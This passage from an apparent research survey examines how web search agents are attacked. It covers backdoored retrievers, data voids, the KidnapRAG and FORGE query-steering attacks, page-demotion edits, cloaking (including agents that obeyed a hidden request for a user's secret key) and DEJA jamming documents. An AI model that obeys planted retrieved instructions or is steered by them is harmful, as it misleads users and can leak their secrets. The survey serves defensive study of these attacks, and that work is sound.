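| Suppress supporting evidence | 55.5 | 54.0 | 25.6 | – |
| Keep one existing document in view | 59.4 | 57.0 | 28.1 | 2.22 and 3.00 |
| Prolong the search (strongest version) | 57.4 | 54.8 | 25.9 | 2.23 and 3.97 |

The supplier suppresses evidence by training the retriever to rank low-relevance passages above the supporting ones whenever the trigger appears. In tests with two retrievers, two datasets and three triggers, this lowered F1 by 18.8 to 30.9 points. The losses were larger on HotpotQA than on TriviaQA, whose trivia questions a model can more often answer from memory.

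Some of the agents gave up and others answered wrongly. When asked who wrote *Empire of the Sun*, the agent normally found J. G. Ballard with one search. With the trigger, it searched five times, reached its limit and reported no answer. When asked which of two people was older, the agent with the trigger searched three times instead of two and named the wrong person. A wrong answer is worse for the user than no answer, because nothing in the reply suggests that evidence was missing.

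Nobody has to insert the trigger if users' questions already contain it. Xu and colleagues also ran 90 unmodified questions that contained the word "author", and F1 fell by 13.9 to 34.7 points compared with the original retrievers. The sample is small, but it shows that a supplier could degrade answers on a particular subject by choosing a trigger word that people use when they ask about it.

For the second aim, the researchers picked the Wikipedia article on Pavia Cathedral, which is irrelevant to most of the questions. With the trigger present, the article was among the top three results in every round for at least 99.8% of questions and ranked first in more than 99.7% of all rounds, even though the agent changed its queries. Some wrong answers seem to have come from the article. When asked which helicopter carries the US president, the agent answered "Leonardo da Vinci", a name that the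 article mentions. The researchers caution that such cases don't establish what caused the answer. An adversary would presumably choose an accurate document that is closer to the user's subject and favours the adversary's side. The experiment didn't test how persuasive such a document would be.

For the third aim, the supplier trains a separate model on logs of earlier searches to predict which passages tend to come just before an agent stops. The supplier then trains the retriever to favour passages associated with further searching. In the strongest version, the number of searches rose by 78.5% on HotpotQA and 87.9% on TriviaQA, and the time to finish rose by 80% and 126%. This would raise an operator's costs considerably, but the searches did end. The longest search took 33 rounds, against a limit of 100, and at most six questions in 1,000 overran the space available for the agent's history.

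The aims overlap in practice. Keeping the cathedral in view added about one search per question, although the supplier hadn't trained for that. Prolonging the search reduced accuracy as much as suppressing evidence did. An agent that doesn't receive what it needs tends to search longer and answer worse, so the extra searches don't protect it if they all go through the same retriever.

### What provenance checks would catch

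A provenance check establishes where a file came from and whether anyone has changed it since. The setup in *Backdoor in the Loop* puts the backdoor in before publication, which limits what such checks can do:

| Check | Would catch | Would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Compare the file's signature or hash with the publisher's | A file that someone swapped or altered after release | A backdoor that the publisher built in, or that an intruder added before signing |
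| Accept retrievers only from known suppliers | An impostor with a similar name | A dishonest or compromised supplier |
| Require a record of the training data and of any earlier model used | An untrusted ancestor, if the record is honest | Poisoned examples that the supplier leaves out of the record |
| Retrain from the published data and code | A backdoor that came from undisclosed examples | A backdoor that is already in the published data or the starting model |

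Signatures are worth having because they take little effort and narrow the list of people who could have inserted a backdoor. But a backdoored retriever can carry a valid signature, which only proves who supplied it. Developers also adapt one another's retrieval models, and the last supplier's signature doesn't verify the earlier suppliers' work. Retraining gives the strongest assurance in the table, but users download retrievers precisely to avoid training them.

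An ordinary accuracy test would probably miss the backdoor too. Only 0.8% of TriviaQA questions contain the word "author", or about eight in a sample of 1,000. If F1 fell by 26 points on each of those, the average would fall by only 0.2 points. Without the trigger, the evidence-suppressing retrievers scored within 1.92 points of the originals, and sometimes above them.

Users often train a downloaded retriever further on their own data, but further training did not remove the backdoor in these tests. After training on 27,500 clean examples, the best triggered F1 on HotpotQA was 25.5, compared with 25.6 before. Removing the 30% of weights with the smallest values and then retraining also gave 25.5.

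Behavioural tests can find some of the tampering that provenance checks miss. Xu and colleagues tried seven detectors, and five separated triggered questions from ordinary ones fairly well when the supplier had not tried to hide the suppression backdoor. However, the detectors only classify individual questions, so they don't establish whether a retriever is safe to install. The researchers also found that a supplier can make such a backdoor harder to detect while keeping it working.

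A simpler test is to count how often the retriever returns each document. The backdoored E5 retriever ranked the article on Pavia Cathedral in the top three for 2.6% of the HotpotQA questions even without the trigger, while the original never did. That rate would stand out in a corpus of millions of passages. Counting would be less useful against the suppression backdoor, which doesn't promote one particular document. To detect that backdoor, a user could add common words to test questions and look for any word that sharply changes the results. This should expose a single-word trigger like "author", but there are too many possible phrases to try them all.

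## Can a document decide what the agent searches for next?

An adversary who can only publish pages can still steer an agent's queries, because the agent reads earlier results before writing each new query. The adversary gains most if a page leads the agent to search for something that nobody else has written about.

### Search terms that only one party has written about

Golebiewski and boyd (2018), in *Data Voids*, call a search term a "data void" when the available material on it is "limited, non-existent, or deeply problematic". One of their examples is Harrold-Oklaunion, a Texas town of roughly 500 people. When they searched for it, most of the first page came from weather, property and directory services that generate a page for every town in the country. They judged that anyone could get a new page about the town into those results with a little search optimisation. Most searchers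 would then see it, since fewer than 3% of Bing queries lead to the second page of results.

People can come across a void by accident, or a manipulator can lead them there by building pages around a term and then spreading the term where people will notice it, for example on talk radio or in a Wikipedia article. Dylann Roof, who murdered nine Black churchgoers in Charleston in 2015, wrote that his radicalisation began when he read a Wikipedia article and then searched for a phrase about Black people's crimes against white people. The first site he came to belonged to a white supremacist group. According to Golebiewski and boyd, nobody outside white supremacist communities was making websites that used the phrase. News coverage of the murders later added other material to the results, and white nationalists moved on to a new phrase.

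A void can also open suddenly. Hardly anyone had searched for Sutherland Springs before a gunman attacked a church there in November 2017. People on Twitter and Reddit then tried to link the town and the gunman to the left-wing movement Antifa, and within hours they had influenced the first page of search results, before articles debunking the link appeared.

Manipulators can create a void by inventing the term themselves. The later edition of Golebiewski and boyd's *Data Voids* lists "strategic new terms" among five types of void. The Resource Centre on Media Freedom in Europe (2019) summarises the main example of this type, "crisis actors", a name that members of conspiracy forums coined for survivors and parents after the 2012 shooting at Sandy Hook Elementary School. The phrase reached national news six years later, after another shooting. In Data & Society's *Making Sense of Data Voids*,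 boyd recalls that the people building content around new terms were surrounding each term with material, not trying to attract visitors to a single website, so a reader who compared pages would find that they agreed.

A document can hide counter-evidence, without removing or outranking it, by leading the agent to search for a term that the counter-evidence doesn't use. Suppose a supplement maker invents a name for a known side effect and publishes five pages under that name, all reporting that the effect is harmless. Independent studies that found harm use the established medical name. An agent that switches to the invented name finds the maker's pages and misses the studies, which are still in the corpus and would still rank first for the established name.

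The five pages are hardly evidence about the supplement, since the maker would have published them either way. Recall@k reveals the problem only when it is computed for the root query. For the new query, the retriever has nothing to miss, because no legitimate document uses the invented name.

Chatbots that search the web also depend on whatever pages exist for an obscure search term. In *LLMs grooming or data voids*, Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) put 13 questions about Kremlin-linked claims to ChatGPT-4o, Copilot, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok-2 and collected 416 answers. Of these, 34 cited the Pravda network, a group of Kremlin-linked websites. Fourteen of the 34 answered highly specific questions from the monitoring company NewsGuard, and the other 20 answered questions that the researchers wrote to match details found only in Pravda stories. Only four of the 34 answers used the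 links to support a false claim.

Alyukov and colleagues attribute the citations to data voids and find little evidence that anyone had successfully "groomed" the chatbots by flooding the web with falsehoods. Lawfare, however, attributes some such failures to deliberate attempts to corrupt AI systems. Both could be right, because an adversary can fill a void on purpose, and a citation doesn't reveal why someone wrote the page. The researchers in this audit supplied the obscure question themselves, but an adversary exploiting a void on a common subject has to get the agent to ask such a question.

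### KidnapRAG: a detour through planted pages

In *KidnapRAG*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) built an attack that uses documents to decide what the agent searches for next. The adversary can publish pages but has no access to the model, its prompts or the retriever. It picks a question and the output it wants the agent to give, then proceeds in four steps.

1. The adversary puts the question to the agent and notes the queries that the agent displays while it works.
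2. For each of those queries, the adversary publishes five "bait" documents. They match the query closely, cast doubt on what the agent was about to look up, and recommend a search for an invented name.
3. The search for that name returns "chain-link" documents. These tell the agent that it is on the right track and recommend a further search, which returns the next set.
4. The last search returns documents that direct the agent to give the adversary's output.

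Only the bait has to compete with genuine pages for a place in the search results. Nothing else in the corpus mentions the invented name, so a search for it will return the later documents without any tailoring. The adversary can write them once and reuse them for any question.

In one run, the question was whether two plants, Broughtonia and Laeliocattleya, are both orchids. The bait claimed that Broughtonia was not a valid genus and recommended searching for a quotation from a nonexistent person. The agent's next five searches were about this person, and it then gave the adversary's output without ever looking up Laeliocattleya. When the researchers planted a simpler attack for the same question, the agent noticed the conflicting information and searched for Laeliocattleya.

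Choi and colleagues tested two kinds of agent. One follows the ReAct loop, and the other, WebThinker, is designed for models trained to reason at length. The researchers used 100 questions from each of three datasets, with corpora of 48,315 to 5.2 million documents. The output they tried to produce was a harmful phrase unrelated to the question. Exact match in these tests is more lenient than usual, because it counts any reply that contains the correct answer. These are the results on HotpotQA:

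| Agent and model | Exact match, no attack | Exact match, KidnapRAG | Attack success, KidnapRAG | Attack success, PoisonedRAG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct, Qwen2.5-32B | 0.68 | 0.20 | 0.39 | 0.08 |
| ReAct, Llama-3.3-70B | 0.75 | 0.20 | 0.64 | 0.08 |
| WebThinker, QwQ-32B | 0.71 | 0.35 | 0.51 | 0.04 |
| WebThinker, DeepSeek-R1-32B | 0.68 | 0.46 | 0.23 | 0.09 |

PoisonedRAG misled GPT-4 and PaLM 2 on 97% of questions when they retrieved once, but its success rate here was below 10%. The targets differ, since the original experiment used plausible wrong answers, but agents that can search again do seem better at setting aside a single bad set of results. In most cases, KidnapRAG succeeded more often on the other two datasets than on HotpotQA, with a success rate as high as 0.78 with Llama on MuSiQue.

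KidnapRAG's advantage over other attacks depends on the model. With Qwen2.5-32B, its success rate on HotpotQA was 0.39, compared with 0.35 for a much simpler planted text that pretends the task is finished and then gives a new instruction. The difference between these two attacks was not statistically significant on any of the three datasets for this model, but it was significant on all three for the other three models. The table also reports success rates for the best of five chain lengths for each model and dataset, which somewhat overstates the attack's effectiveness. For Llama on HotpotQA, the rates ranged from 0.46 to 0.64 across the five lengths.

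A version of DeepSeek-R1-32B trained specifically to search within WebThinker resisted best. The experiment can't show whether the model or the agent design caused the resistance, because no model ran in both designs. The ReAct agents could write at most 100 tokens per step, which left them little room to reconsider a strange recommendation.

### What the detour does on its own

The researchers removed one kind of document at a time to see which parts of the attack mattered. These results are also for HotpotQA:

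| Documents planted | Llama-3.3-70B: exact match | Llama-3.3-70B: success | QwQ-32B: exact match | QwQ-32B: success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.75 | – | 0.71 | – |
| The full set | 0.20 | 0.64 | 0.35 | 0.51 |
| No bait | 0.56 | 0.18 | 0.61 | 0.09 |
| No chain-links | 0.19 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.19 |
| No final documents | 0.18 | 0.00 | 0.61 | 0.00 |
| All the content merged into one document | 0.33 | 0.19 | 0.68 | 0.06 |

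The same text misled the agents far more often when it arrived in stages, each in answer to a query they had just written, than when it was merged.

Without the final documents, no planted page contained the adversary's output, so the attack could not succeed by its own measure. Llama's accuracy still fell from 0.75 to 0.18, because the agent used up its effort on an invented subject and no longer found or gave the right answer. Withheld evidence probably accounts for part of this loss, but the experiment doesn't isolate its effect, because the bait also took up places in the original search results and contained instructions to distrust the correct answer. QwQ lost only 10 points in the same test, so it recovered from most of these detours.

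Searching more does not help if the additional queries are also misdirected. It also did not help against the backdoored retriever of Xu and colleagues, but KidnapRAG works even with a retriever that has no backdoor and correctly returns the best matches for a misdirected query.

The effect of three defences against the attack varied by model. One repeats the user's question after the retrieved text, another marks retrieved text so that the model can tell it from instructions, and the third filters out suspicious documents. For QwQ on HotpotQA, they lowered the attack's success rate from 0.51 to between 0.10 and 0.18. For Llama, repeating the question did not help (0.66, compared with 0.64 without a defence), and filtering lowered the rate to 0.40.

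Marking the text lowered Llama's rate to 0.22, the lowest of the three, but exact match fell to 0.11, below the 0.20 that the agent scored with no defence. The agent had mostly stopped repeating the adversary's phrase but still rarely found the answer. Marking can't explain the low score, since the same agent scored at least 0.42 with marked text under every other attack.

A content filter was even less useful against KidnapRAG. Choi and colleagues ran OpenAI's moderation tool on the agents' reasoning up to the point where they retrieved the document with the adversary's output. For the Qwen agent on HotpotQA, the tool flagged at least 77% of cases under each of the other attacks and none under KidnapRAG. The tool is designed to detect harmful content, and searching for an obscure quotation isn't harmful.

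The attack as described relies on seeing the agent's queries, which several commercial services display. The researchers also tested WebThinker with the queries and reasoning hidden from the adversary. On HotpotQA, the attack's success rate fell from 0.51 to 0.38 with QwQ and stayed at 0.23 with DeepSeek. On the other two datasets, it fell by 0.10 to 0.27. Hiding the queries makes the attack less reliable but doesn't stop an adversary who knows the question.

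### FORGE: planted pages in a research plan

An adversary can interfere earlier with agents that write long reports, because these agents plan before they do most of their searching. The open-source agent gpt-researcher, for example, splits the root query into subtasks, searches for each one, writes a short report on it and combines the results. At greater research depth, each short report leads to another round of planning and searching.

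Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *FORGE*, target the plan. The agent first runs a preliminary search, which returns a set of documents $D_0$, and a planner $L$ then writes the list of subtasks from the root query and those documents:

$$T = L(Q, D_0)$$

If planted documents rank highly in $D_0$, one of the subtasks may be about the adversary's subject. The agent then searches for that subtask using the adversary's vocabulary and retrieves more of the planted documents. The short report on the subtask is based on them, and their claims end up in the final report.

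The documents do this by argument. Each leads step by step from a premise that few readers would dispute to a claim. Later documents cite the earlier ones as established findings, and the last presents the adversary's claim as the conclusion they all reach. To the agent, these look like five sources in agreement. If it treats them as independent, it becomes more confident with each one, even though a single author wrote all five.

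In one example, a user asks about the current state of commercial nuclear fusion. The adversary wants the report to claim that magnetic fusion, the mainstream approach, has failed and that sonofusion, which tries to trigger fusion with collapsing bubbles, is taking over. After the preliminary search, the agent made sonofusion one of its subtasks. 85.8% of the documents retrieved during the run contained planted content, and 77.4% of the subtasks leaned towards the adversary's account.

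### The PRISM score

A long report can repeat some planted claims and reject others, so a yes-or-no success rate would be too crude. Pan and colleagues devised a severity score called PRISM. A language model extracts 30 claims from the report, classifies each one, and judges whether it matches any claim in the planted documents. A claim that matches counts as infected. The score is the infected share of the total weight:

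$$\text{PRISM} = \frac{\sum_{c} \text{infected}(c)\, w(c)}{\sum_{c} w(c)}$$

Here $\text{infected}(c)$ is 1 for an infected claim and 0 otherwise. The weight $w(c)$ is 4 for a factual claim, 5 for a recommendation, 6 for a comparative judgement, 7 for a causal explanation, and 8 for a framing claim, meaning one about how to view the whole topic.

The weights greatly affect a PRISM score. A report with 18 factual claims, 6 causal ones and 6 framing ones has a total weight of 162. Infecting six factual claims gives a score of 24/162, or 14.8%, while infecting the six framing claims gives 48/162, or 29.6%, even though a fifth of the claims are infected in both cases. The score is therefore not the share of claims that are false, or the share of runs in which the attack worked.

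Pan and colleagues chose the weights themselves and did not calibrate them against readers' beliefs. They tried five other weightings, and the attack's effect rose with the number of planted documents under all of them. The choice of scoring model affects the results slightly. Seven models gave average scores from 23.8% to 28.2% for the same ten runs. Human checkers agreed with 94.7% of the 300 infection judgements they reviewed.

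### How far the reports changed

The researchers ran gpt-researcher with OpenAI's o4-mini for planning, GPT-4.1 for writing and GPT-4o-mini for searching and filtering. In the main setting, which they call the network setting, each search fetched real pages from the web. The researchers then added planted documents and ranked everything together by a mix of keyword and embedding scores. They kept only as many documents as the search had originally returned, so each planted document they kept replaced a real one.

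With five planted documents per question, PRISM averaged 26.4% over 25 questions. It averaged 28.0% when the adversary instead controlled the agent's own document store, so competition from real pages gave little protection at this number. The results varied considerably by topic in the network setting:

| Type of question | PRISM with five planted documents |
|---|---|
| Comparing methods | 14.2% |
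| Controversial issues | 18.2% |
| Historical development | 30.9% |
| Surveys of facts | 33.5% |
| Forecasting trends | 35.1% |

Pan and colleagues suggest that comparison questions force the report into a structure that is hard to redirect, while forecasting questions offer few firm facts to contradict a causal story. Each average covers only five questions, so the order of neighbouring categories may be unreliable.

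In a test on ten of the questions, the full attack scored 38.5%. The score fell to 27.9% when each document kept its own reasoning but no longer built on the others, and to 20.6% when the documents had neither reasoning nor links. PoisonedRAG scored 23.0% on the same questions. Linked and unlinked documents both infected about 38% of factual claims, but linking them raised the infected share of framing claims from 28.4% to 49.5% and spread more of the adversary's causal explanations.

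These scores alone can't establish that the plan was responsible. More planted documents could simply mean more planted text for the agent to copy. To separate the two, the researchers took subtask lists from runs with one planted document and from runs with five, then reran each list with either one or five planted documents available to its searches:

| Source of the subtask list | One planted document available | Five planted documents available |
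|---|---|---|
| A run with one planted document | 14.1% | 14.1% |
| A run with five planted documents | 22.8% | 29.5% |

With the less affected plan, four additional planted documents made no difference, presumably because few of the subtasks led to them. Switching to the more affected plan raised the score by 8.7 points, even though the searches could return only one planted document. This increase is the most direct evidence in either paper that documents can mislead an agent by changing what it looks for. It also explains why Pan and colleagues propose a defence at the planning stage, Root Query Anchoring, which reminds the agent of the root query whenever it writes new subtasks.

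### How slanted framing turns into apparent fact

With three planted documents, PRISM stayed between 13% and 16% at every depth tested, even though deeper research gives the agent more chances to find contrary evidence. The topic results for three planted documents average 23.6%, so absolute scores evidently vary a good deal between seemingly similar experiments. Depth did change the kind of claim infected. Shallow reports openly adopted the adversary's framing, while deeper ones stated more of the adversary's claims as plain fact.

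In a report on industrial policy at depth 2, the agent cited recent theories to argue that market neutrality is a myth and a strategic weakness. At depth 4, it answered the same question by stating that government intervention can increase the impact of investment up to fivefold and that a cascade of public support raises patents per worker by 250%. Reports on solar cells changed similarly, from announcing a paradigm shift at the shallower depth to giving invented field measurements at the deeper one, including an efficiency loss of over 40% in eight months of desert sunlight.

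Each round summarises the previous round's summaries. Repeated summarising drops an argument's author and hedges but keeps the figures, because they are short and specific. A reader of a report built over more rounds is less likely to notice the slant, and may not realise that the numbers came from the same few pages.

PRISM may understate this problem because it gives a framing claim a weight of 8 and a factual claim a weight of 4. The score falls when a report replaces an infected framing claim with an infected factual one, so it could stay steady at greater depth even as the number of infected claims rises.

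### What the two attacks require, and how far the results carry

KidnapRAG replaces the agent's query with one on an unrelated subject, while FORGE keeps the agent on the user's subject but changes which parts of it the agent investigates. This makes FORGE's steering harder to notice in the query log. Anyone reading the log would see that a query about a fictitious person's quotation has nothing to do with orchids, but a subtask on sonofusion looks reasonable in a report on fusion.

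KidnapRAG's documents also contain orders about what the agent should search for and what it should answer. Its results therefore partly measure how readily a model obeys retrieved text, and a model trained to ignore such orders might never start the searches they call for. FORGE's documents use arguments and fabricated findings instead of orders.

A KidnapRAG adversary has to know the exact question and does better if it can watch the agent's queries. A FORGE adversary cannot see users' queries, so it has to anticipate the topic well enough for its documents to rank in the preliminary search. Topics are much easier to guess than exact questions, so FORGE is more practical for attacking many users. Both adversaries also need a search engine to index their pages and rank them highly.

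The experiments are least realistic on that last condition. Choi and colleagues searched a fixed corpus with a single dense retriever. Pan and colleagues used real web pages but inserted the planted ones into the pool themselves, without accounting for a site's authority, a page's age or spam filtering. For this reason, they describe their network scores as an upper bound. On the same ten questions, FORGE scored 38.5% with gpt-researcher, 15.9% with the agent DeerFlow and 7.5% with Perplexica, whose stricter source selection removed most or all of the planted documents for some questions.

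The agents ran on models from 2024 and 2025, and neither team attacked a commercial research product. Newer models may be quicker to abandon an odd line of search, but final answers alone won't show when they do. *Evaluating Deep-Search Agents under Hierarchical Web Evidence Poisoning* (2026) addresses this with a benchmark that plants false claims about a fabricated entity and records every search and result that follows. FORGE's comparison of subtask lists will probably carry over to other systems better than its headline scores, because it held the number of planted documents constant and still showed that the plan changed the report.

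## How can a document be kept out of the agent's view?

An adversary can also target the document instead of the agent's queries. Before a page can inform an answer, a search engine has to index it, the retriever has to rank it in the top-k, the website has to serve it when the agent opens the link, and the model has to use it. A page can drop out at any of these stages, either because someone wants to hide it or as a side effect of an unrelated decision.

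### Never indexed

Crawlers are programs that collect web pages for a search index or to train a model. A site owner can ask them to stay away with a file called robots.txt, which lists the parts of the site that each crawler may visit, but crawlers can ignore it.

*Is Misinformation More Open?* (Steinacker-Olsztyn, Gosain and Dao, 2025) compared 3,369 reputable news sites with 710 misinformation sites, as rated by Media Bias/Fact Check. Among sites with a robots.txt file, 60.0% of the reputable ones completely blocked at least one AI crawler, compared with 9.1% of the misinformation sites. The reputable share was 23% in September 2023.

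These figures overstate the loss to search agents, because many of the blocked crawlers collect training data. *FP-Agent* (2026) distinguishes training crawlers from those that build search indexes and those that work for assistants, and a site can block training crawlers while admitting the others. But in May 2025, 45% of the reputable sites also disallowed ChatGPT-User, which OpenAI uses to open pages at a user's request, while no AI crawler was disallowed by more than 5% of the misinformation sites. An agent that obeyed these rules could therefore read a larger share of the misinformation sites than of the reputable ones.

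News sites block crawlers far more often than most other sites do. In a broader sample of websites, *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases* (2025) found that 6.5% disallowed ChatGPT-User and 4.0% disallowed Google's search crawler. An agent therefore loses the most sources on current affairs, where its training data is also least likely to help.

Publishers have a commercial reason to block AI crawlers, which collect many pages for each visitor they bring in. According to Cloudflare data cited in *Towards an Agent-First Web* (2026), in mid-2025 Google's search crawler collected about 14 pages for every visitor Google sent to a site. OpenAI's crawler collected 1,700 and Anthropic's 73,000. Cloudflare, which carries over 16% of internet traffic, began blocking AI crawlers by default in July 2025. Some news outlets admit only the AI crawler of a company that has paid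 for a licence, so two agents given the same question may have access to different evidence.

A person and an agent can also find different pages through the same company. Many sites allow Google's search crawler but disallow Google-Extended, a name that controls whether Google may use a page to train and ground its Gemini models, according to *Strategic Response of News Publishers to Generative AI* (2025). In May 2025, 44% of reputable news sites disallowed Google-Extended.

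When reputable sites name an AI crawler in robots.txt, they block it from the whole site 98.4% of the time. Deliberate hiding would probably be more selective. A company that wanted to hide a product recall from agents could block only that page, and people could still read the notice. It could do this only on its own site, because it can't edit another site's robots.txt.

Blocking crawlers doesn't reliably keep a page from agents. In *Identifying AI Web Scrapers Using Canary Tokens*, Seiden, Kim and colleagues (2026) built 20 websites that gave each visiting crawler its own version of certain details, then asked 18 commercial chatbots about the sites. The details in an answer revealed which crawler had collected them. Chatbots often repeated details that only search engines' crawlers had received. Once a search engine or chatbot company had indexed a site, changing robots.txt or taking the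 site offline did little to keep the site's content out of answers.

A page that bars AI crawlers but admits search engines may still reach an agent, possibly in an outdated version. Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues recorded the sites' rules but didn't check what agents read, so their figures don't show how much blocking changes answers.

### Ranked too low

An indexed page can still rank too low for the agent to see it. A backdoored retriever or a flood of other pages can cause this. In *Someone Hid It!*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2026) lower a page's rank with a small edit to the page itself.

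Their attacker has no more access than a Wikipedia contributor or forum commenter. It can read the document and add a few tokens, ten by default. It doesn't know what users will ask, which retriever they use or what else is in the corpus, and it can't test its edit on the retriever.

Since dense retrievers place texts on the same topic close together, the attacker tries to move the document out of its topic's cluster, which should lower its rank for every query on the topic at once. It works on a substitute encoder $g$ that it can run itself, and looks for the edited document $d'$ that solves

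$$\min_{d'} \max_{X \in \mathcal{X}} \text{sim}(g(d'), g(X)),$$

where $\mathcal{X}$ is the set of texts on the topic. The inner maximum picks out the text that the edited document resembles most, and the attacker makes even that resemblance as weak as possible. Since nobody can list every text on a topic, the method approximates the solution:

1. A language model reads the document and writes sample queries that it could answer.
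2. The method changes the added tokens to make the document less similar to the closest query.
3. It then changes the queries to make them more similar to the edited document.
4. It repeats the second and third steps, so that the edit has to work against queries that keep adapting to it.

This takes about 23 seconds per document.

Li and colleagues expect the edit to work on retrievers that the attacker has never used. They reason that any good retriever has to group texts by topic, so an edit that moves a document out of its topic on one retriever should do the same on others. They checked this grouping with 240 generated texts on 24 topics. On the retriever Qwen1.5-7B, for example, texts on chemical engineering had similarities of 0.67 to 0.90 with one another and at most 0.58 with texts on other topics.

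The argument's weak point is that the grouping describes ordinary texts. A document with ten tokens chosen to fool one encoder is still about its topic, and another encoder may recognise that. The researchers checked this on the real test queries and found that the edit transfers to the target retriever, but usually with a small effect. Among cases where the edit had not raised the document's similarity to the query on the substitute encoder, similarity also failed to rise on the target retriever in 58.9% to 80.0%, depending on the dataset, but it fell by 0.05 or more in only 0.9% to 7.6%.

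The main experiment used four datasets of difficult questions, each with a corpus of 50,000 to 62,000 documents. The researchers edited every relevant document and measured Recall@50, averaged over the four datasets:

| Retriever | Before the edit | After the edit | Relative loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen1.5-7B-Instruct | 0.442 | 0.375 | 15% |
| E5-Mistral-7B-Instruct | 0.396 | 0.354 | 11% |
| Jina-Embeddings-v3 | 0.434 | 0.408 | 6% |
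| SFR-Embedding-Mistral | 0.428 | 0.405 | 5% |
| Embedding-Gemma-300M | 0.419 | 0.399 | 5% |
| Granite-Embedding-R2 | 0.334 | 0.323 | 3% |
| Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B | 0.333 | 0.329 | 1% |

The largest loss was on a close relative of the substitute encoder, Qwen1.5-4B. An attacker who guesses the retriever's family therefore seems to do considerably better than one who doesn't. The losses also varied by subject, as Recall@50 for two of the retrievers shows:

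| Retriever | Economics | Psychology | Biology | Robotics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen1.5-7B-Instruct | 0.409 → 0.309 | 0.493 → 0.440 | 0.553 → 0.519 | 0.311 → 0.231 |
| SFR-Embedding-Mistral | 0.395 → 0.392 | 0.519 → 0.495 | 0.476 → 0.417 | 0.321 → 0.314 |

For comparison, the researchers ran three earlier methods and gave each the actual query. On Qwen1.5-7B, the token-search method GCG lowered average recall to 0.424, and PRADA, which could also query the retriever, lowered it to 0.425. On Gemma, both reached 0.402, almost as low as the new method's 0.399. The third method, an adaptation of PoisonedRAG, asked a language model to write text meant to demote the document. It raised recall on all seven retrievers, probably because the model wrote more about the document's subject.

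After the edit, most of the relevant documents that the retrievers had found before were still in the top 50, so the edit is a weak way to hide any one page. It may work better against agents that read only five or ten results. On Qwen1.5-7B, the relative loss was 20% in the top 25 and 15% in the top 50, but Li and colleagues didn't report results for shorter lists. A reranker, a second model that reorders the retriever's results, can't restore a document that the retriever never passed on. In tests with two retriever-reranker pairs, the edit still lowered ranking quality in nearly every comparison.

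The added tokens in the published example are mostly unrelated programming terms, which a human editor would probably notice and delete. Software that looks for odd text has more trouble detecting such edits. The edit made every document harder for a language model to predict, but on any dataset, at most 11.4% of the edited documents were harder to predict than the hundredth hardest document already in the corpus. Comparing a page with its previous version would reveal the edit more easily.

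Two common design choices should also limit the damage, although the experiment didn't test them. The edit would barely change how a keyword retriever ranks the page, because the original words stay in place. If a system splits pages into passages and embeds each one separately, the added tokens would shift only the embedding of the passage that contains them.

### Refused, or served in another version

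An agent often has to open a page after finding it in the search results, and the website may refuse the request. *Permission Manifests for Web Agents* (2026) describes how site operators who can't tell useful agents from harmful bots block anything that looks automated, using "403 Forbidden" errors, CAPTCHAs and limits on the number of requests. When Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues requested homepages under the name of Anthropic's ClaudeBot, 24.8% of reputable sites and 25.6% of misinformation sites refused, so the gap between the two groups in robots.txt rules doesn't extend to every kind of blocking.

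Tests on homepages can miss much of this. Sakib, Akram and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Landing Page*, sent several kinds of automated browser to 2,000 popular websites. The sites refused the browsers at similar rates on homepages, but refused those running on Playwright, the standard automation tool, more often on deeper pages, where most evidence is. Switching to a modified tool that is harder to detect largely removed this increase. The sites were evidently reacting to signs of automation, so these refusals were a side effect of bot defences rather than an attempt to hide particular pages.

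A site can also show an agent a different page from the one it shows people, a practice called cloaking. Spammers have long used it to show search engines a more attractive page than visitors see. Zychlinski (2025), in *A Whole New World*, lists the signs a site can use to recognise an agent. Many agents send their name with each request, and some companies publish the details needed to recognise their agents. Others connect from a data centre, run on automation software that leaves marks in the browser, or move the mouse in ways that people don't.

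Zychlinski built a site that showed people ordinary software documentation but showed agents a page with a request for a secret key from the user's machine. The coding assistant Cursor complied with each of the three models tested, Claude 4 Sonnet, GPT-5 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The paper doesn't report the number of trials, and the aim was to hijack the agent, so the test demonstrates cloaking but doesn't measure how well it hides evidence.

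*OpenAI’s new browser Atlas falls for AI-targeted Cloaking Attack* (2025), a report by the AI security vendor SPLX, is closer to withheld evidence. SPLX invented five job candidates and put their résumés online. One candidate's page showed AI tools a version with inflated titles and achievements. OpenAI's browser Atlas scored that candidate 88 out of 100 and ranked her first. When SPLX gave the same model the résumés that people see, she scored 26 and came last, while the other four scores stayed the same. SPLX reports only one ranking for each version and supplied the second set as downloaded files instead of web pages, but these limitations alone are unlikely to explain a 62-point difference.

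The canary experiment by Seiden and colleagues offers broader evidence, because its websites were cloaked. Commercial chatbots repeated details that the sites had served to only one crawler. An adversary could use the same technique without lying. For example, a supplement maker could publish a page that lists a side effect but leave the side effect out of the version it serves to agents. A user who followed the agent's citation would see the full page and might assume that the agent had overlooked the warning.

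An agent can check for cloaking by fetching the page a second time as an ordinary browser and comparing the two versions. Some differences will be harmless, since sites also vary their pages by country, date and device. Many of the chatbots that Seiden and colleagues tested already present themselves as ordinary browsers, which defeats a site that checks only the name a visitor gives. Presenting themselves this way also prevents honest publishers from recognising them, and could push those publishers towards stricter blocking.

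### Retrieved but not used

Even evidence in the agent's context may not affect the answer. In an attack called jamming, a planted "blocker" document makes the model refuse to answer. A refusal is easy to notice, so the user can look elsewhere and the operator can investigate.

*Beyond Explicit Refusals* (Zhang, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that aims for a vague answer instead. The Deceptive Evolutionary Jamming Attack (DEJA) plants one document per question. The document repeats the question, continues with text on the same subject so that it ranks highly, and then claims that the matter is disputed or that the records conflict. DEJA exploits the way models trained to be cautious tend to hedge when sources appear to disagree.

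In one example, the question was where the film *The Great Outdoors* takes place. The system normally answered, correctly, Bass Lake, California. With the planted document, it still mentioned Bass Lake but added two other lakes, cited an invented standards body on inconsistencies in the archives, and recommended consulting several sources, so the user had no reason to prefer the right answer.

DEJA improves its documents by trial and error. A language model writes several versions, and the attacker tries them on the system. GPT-4.1 mini then scores each of the system's answers from 1 to 5 for how well it resolves the question, how specific it is and how much information it contains. The best versions are used to write the next set, for up to ten rounds. The target score is 3, because a lower one would be too close to a refusal.

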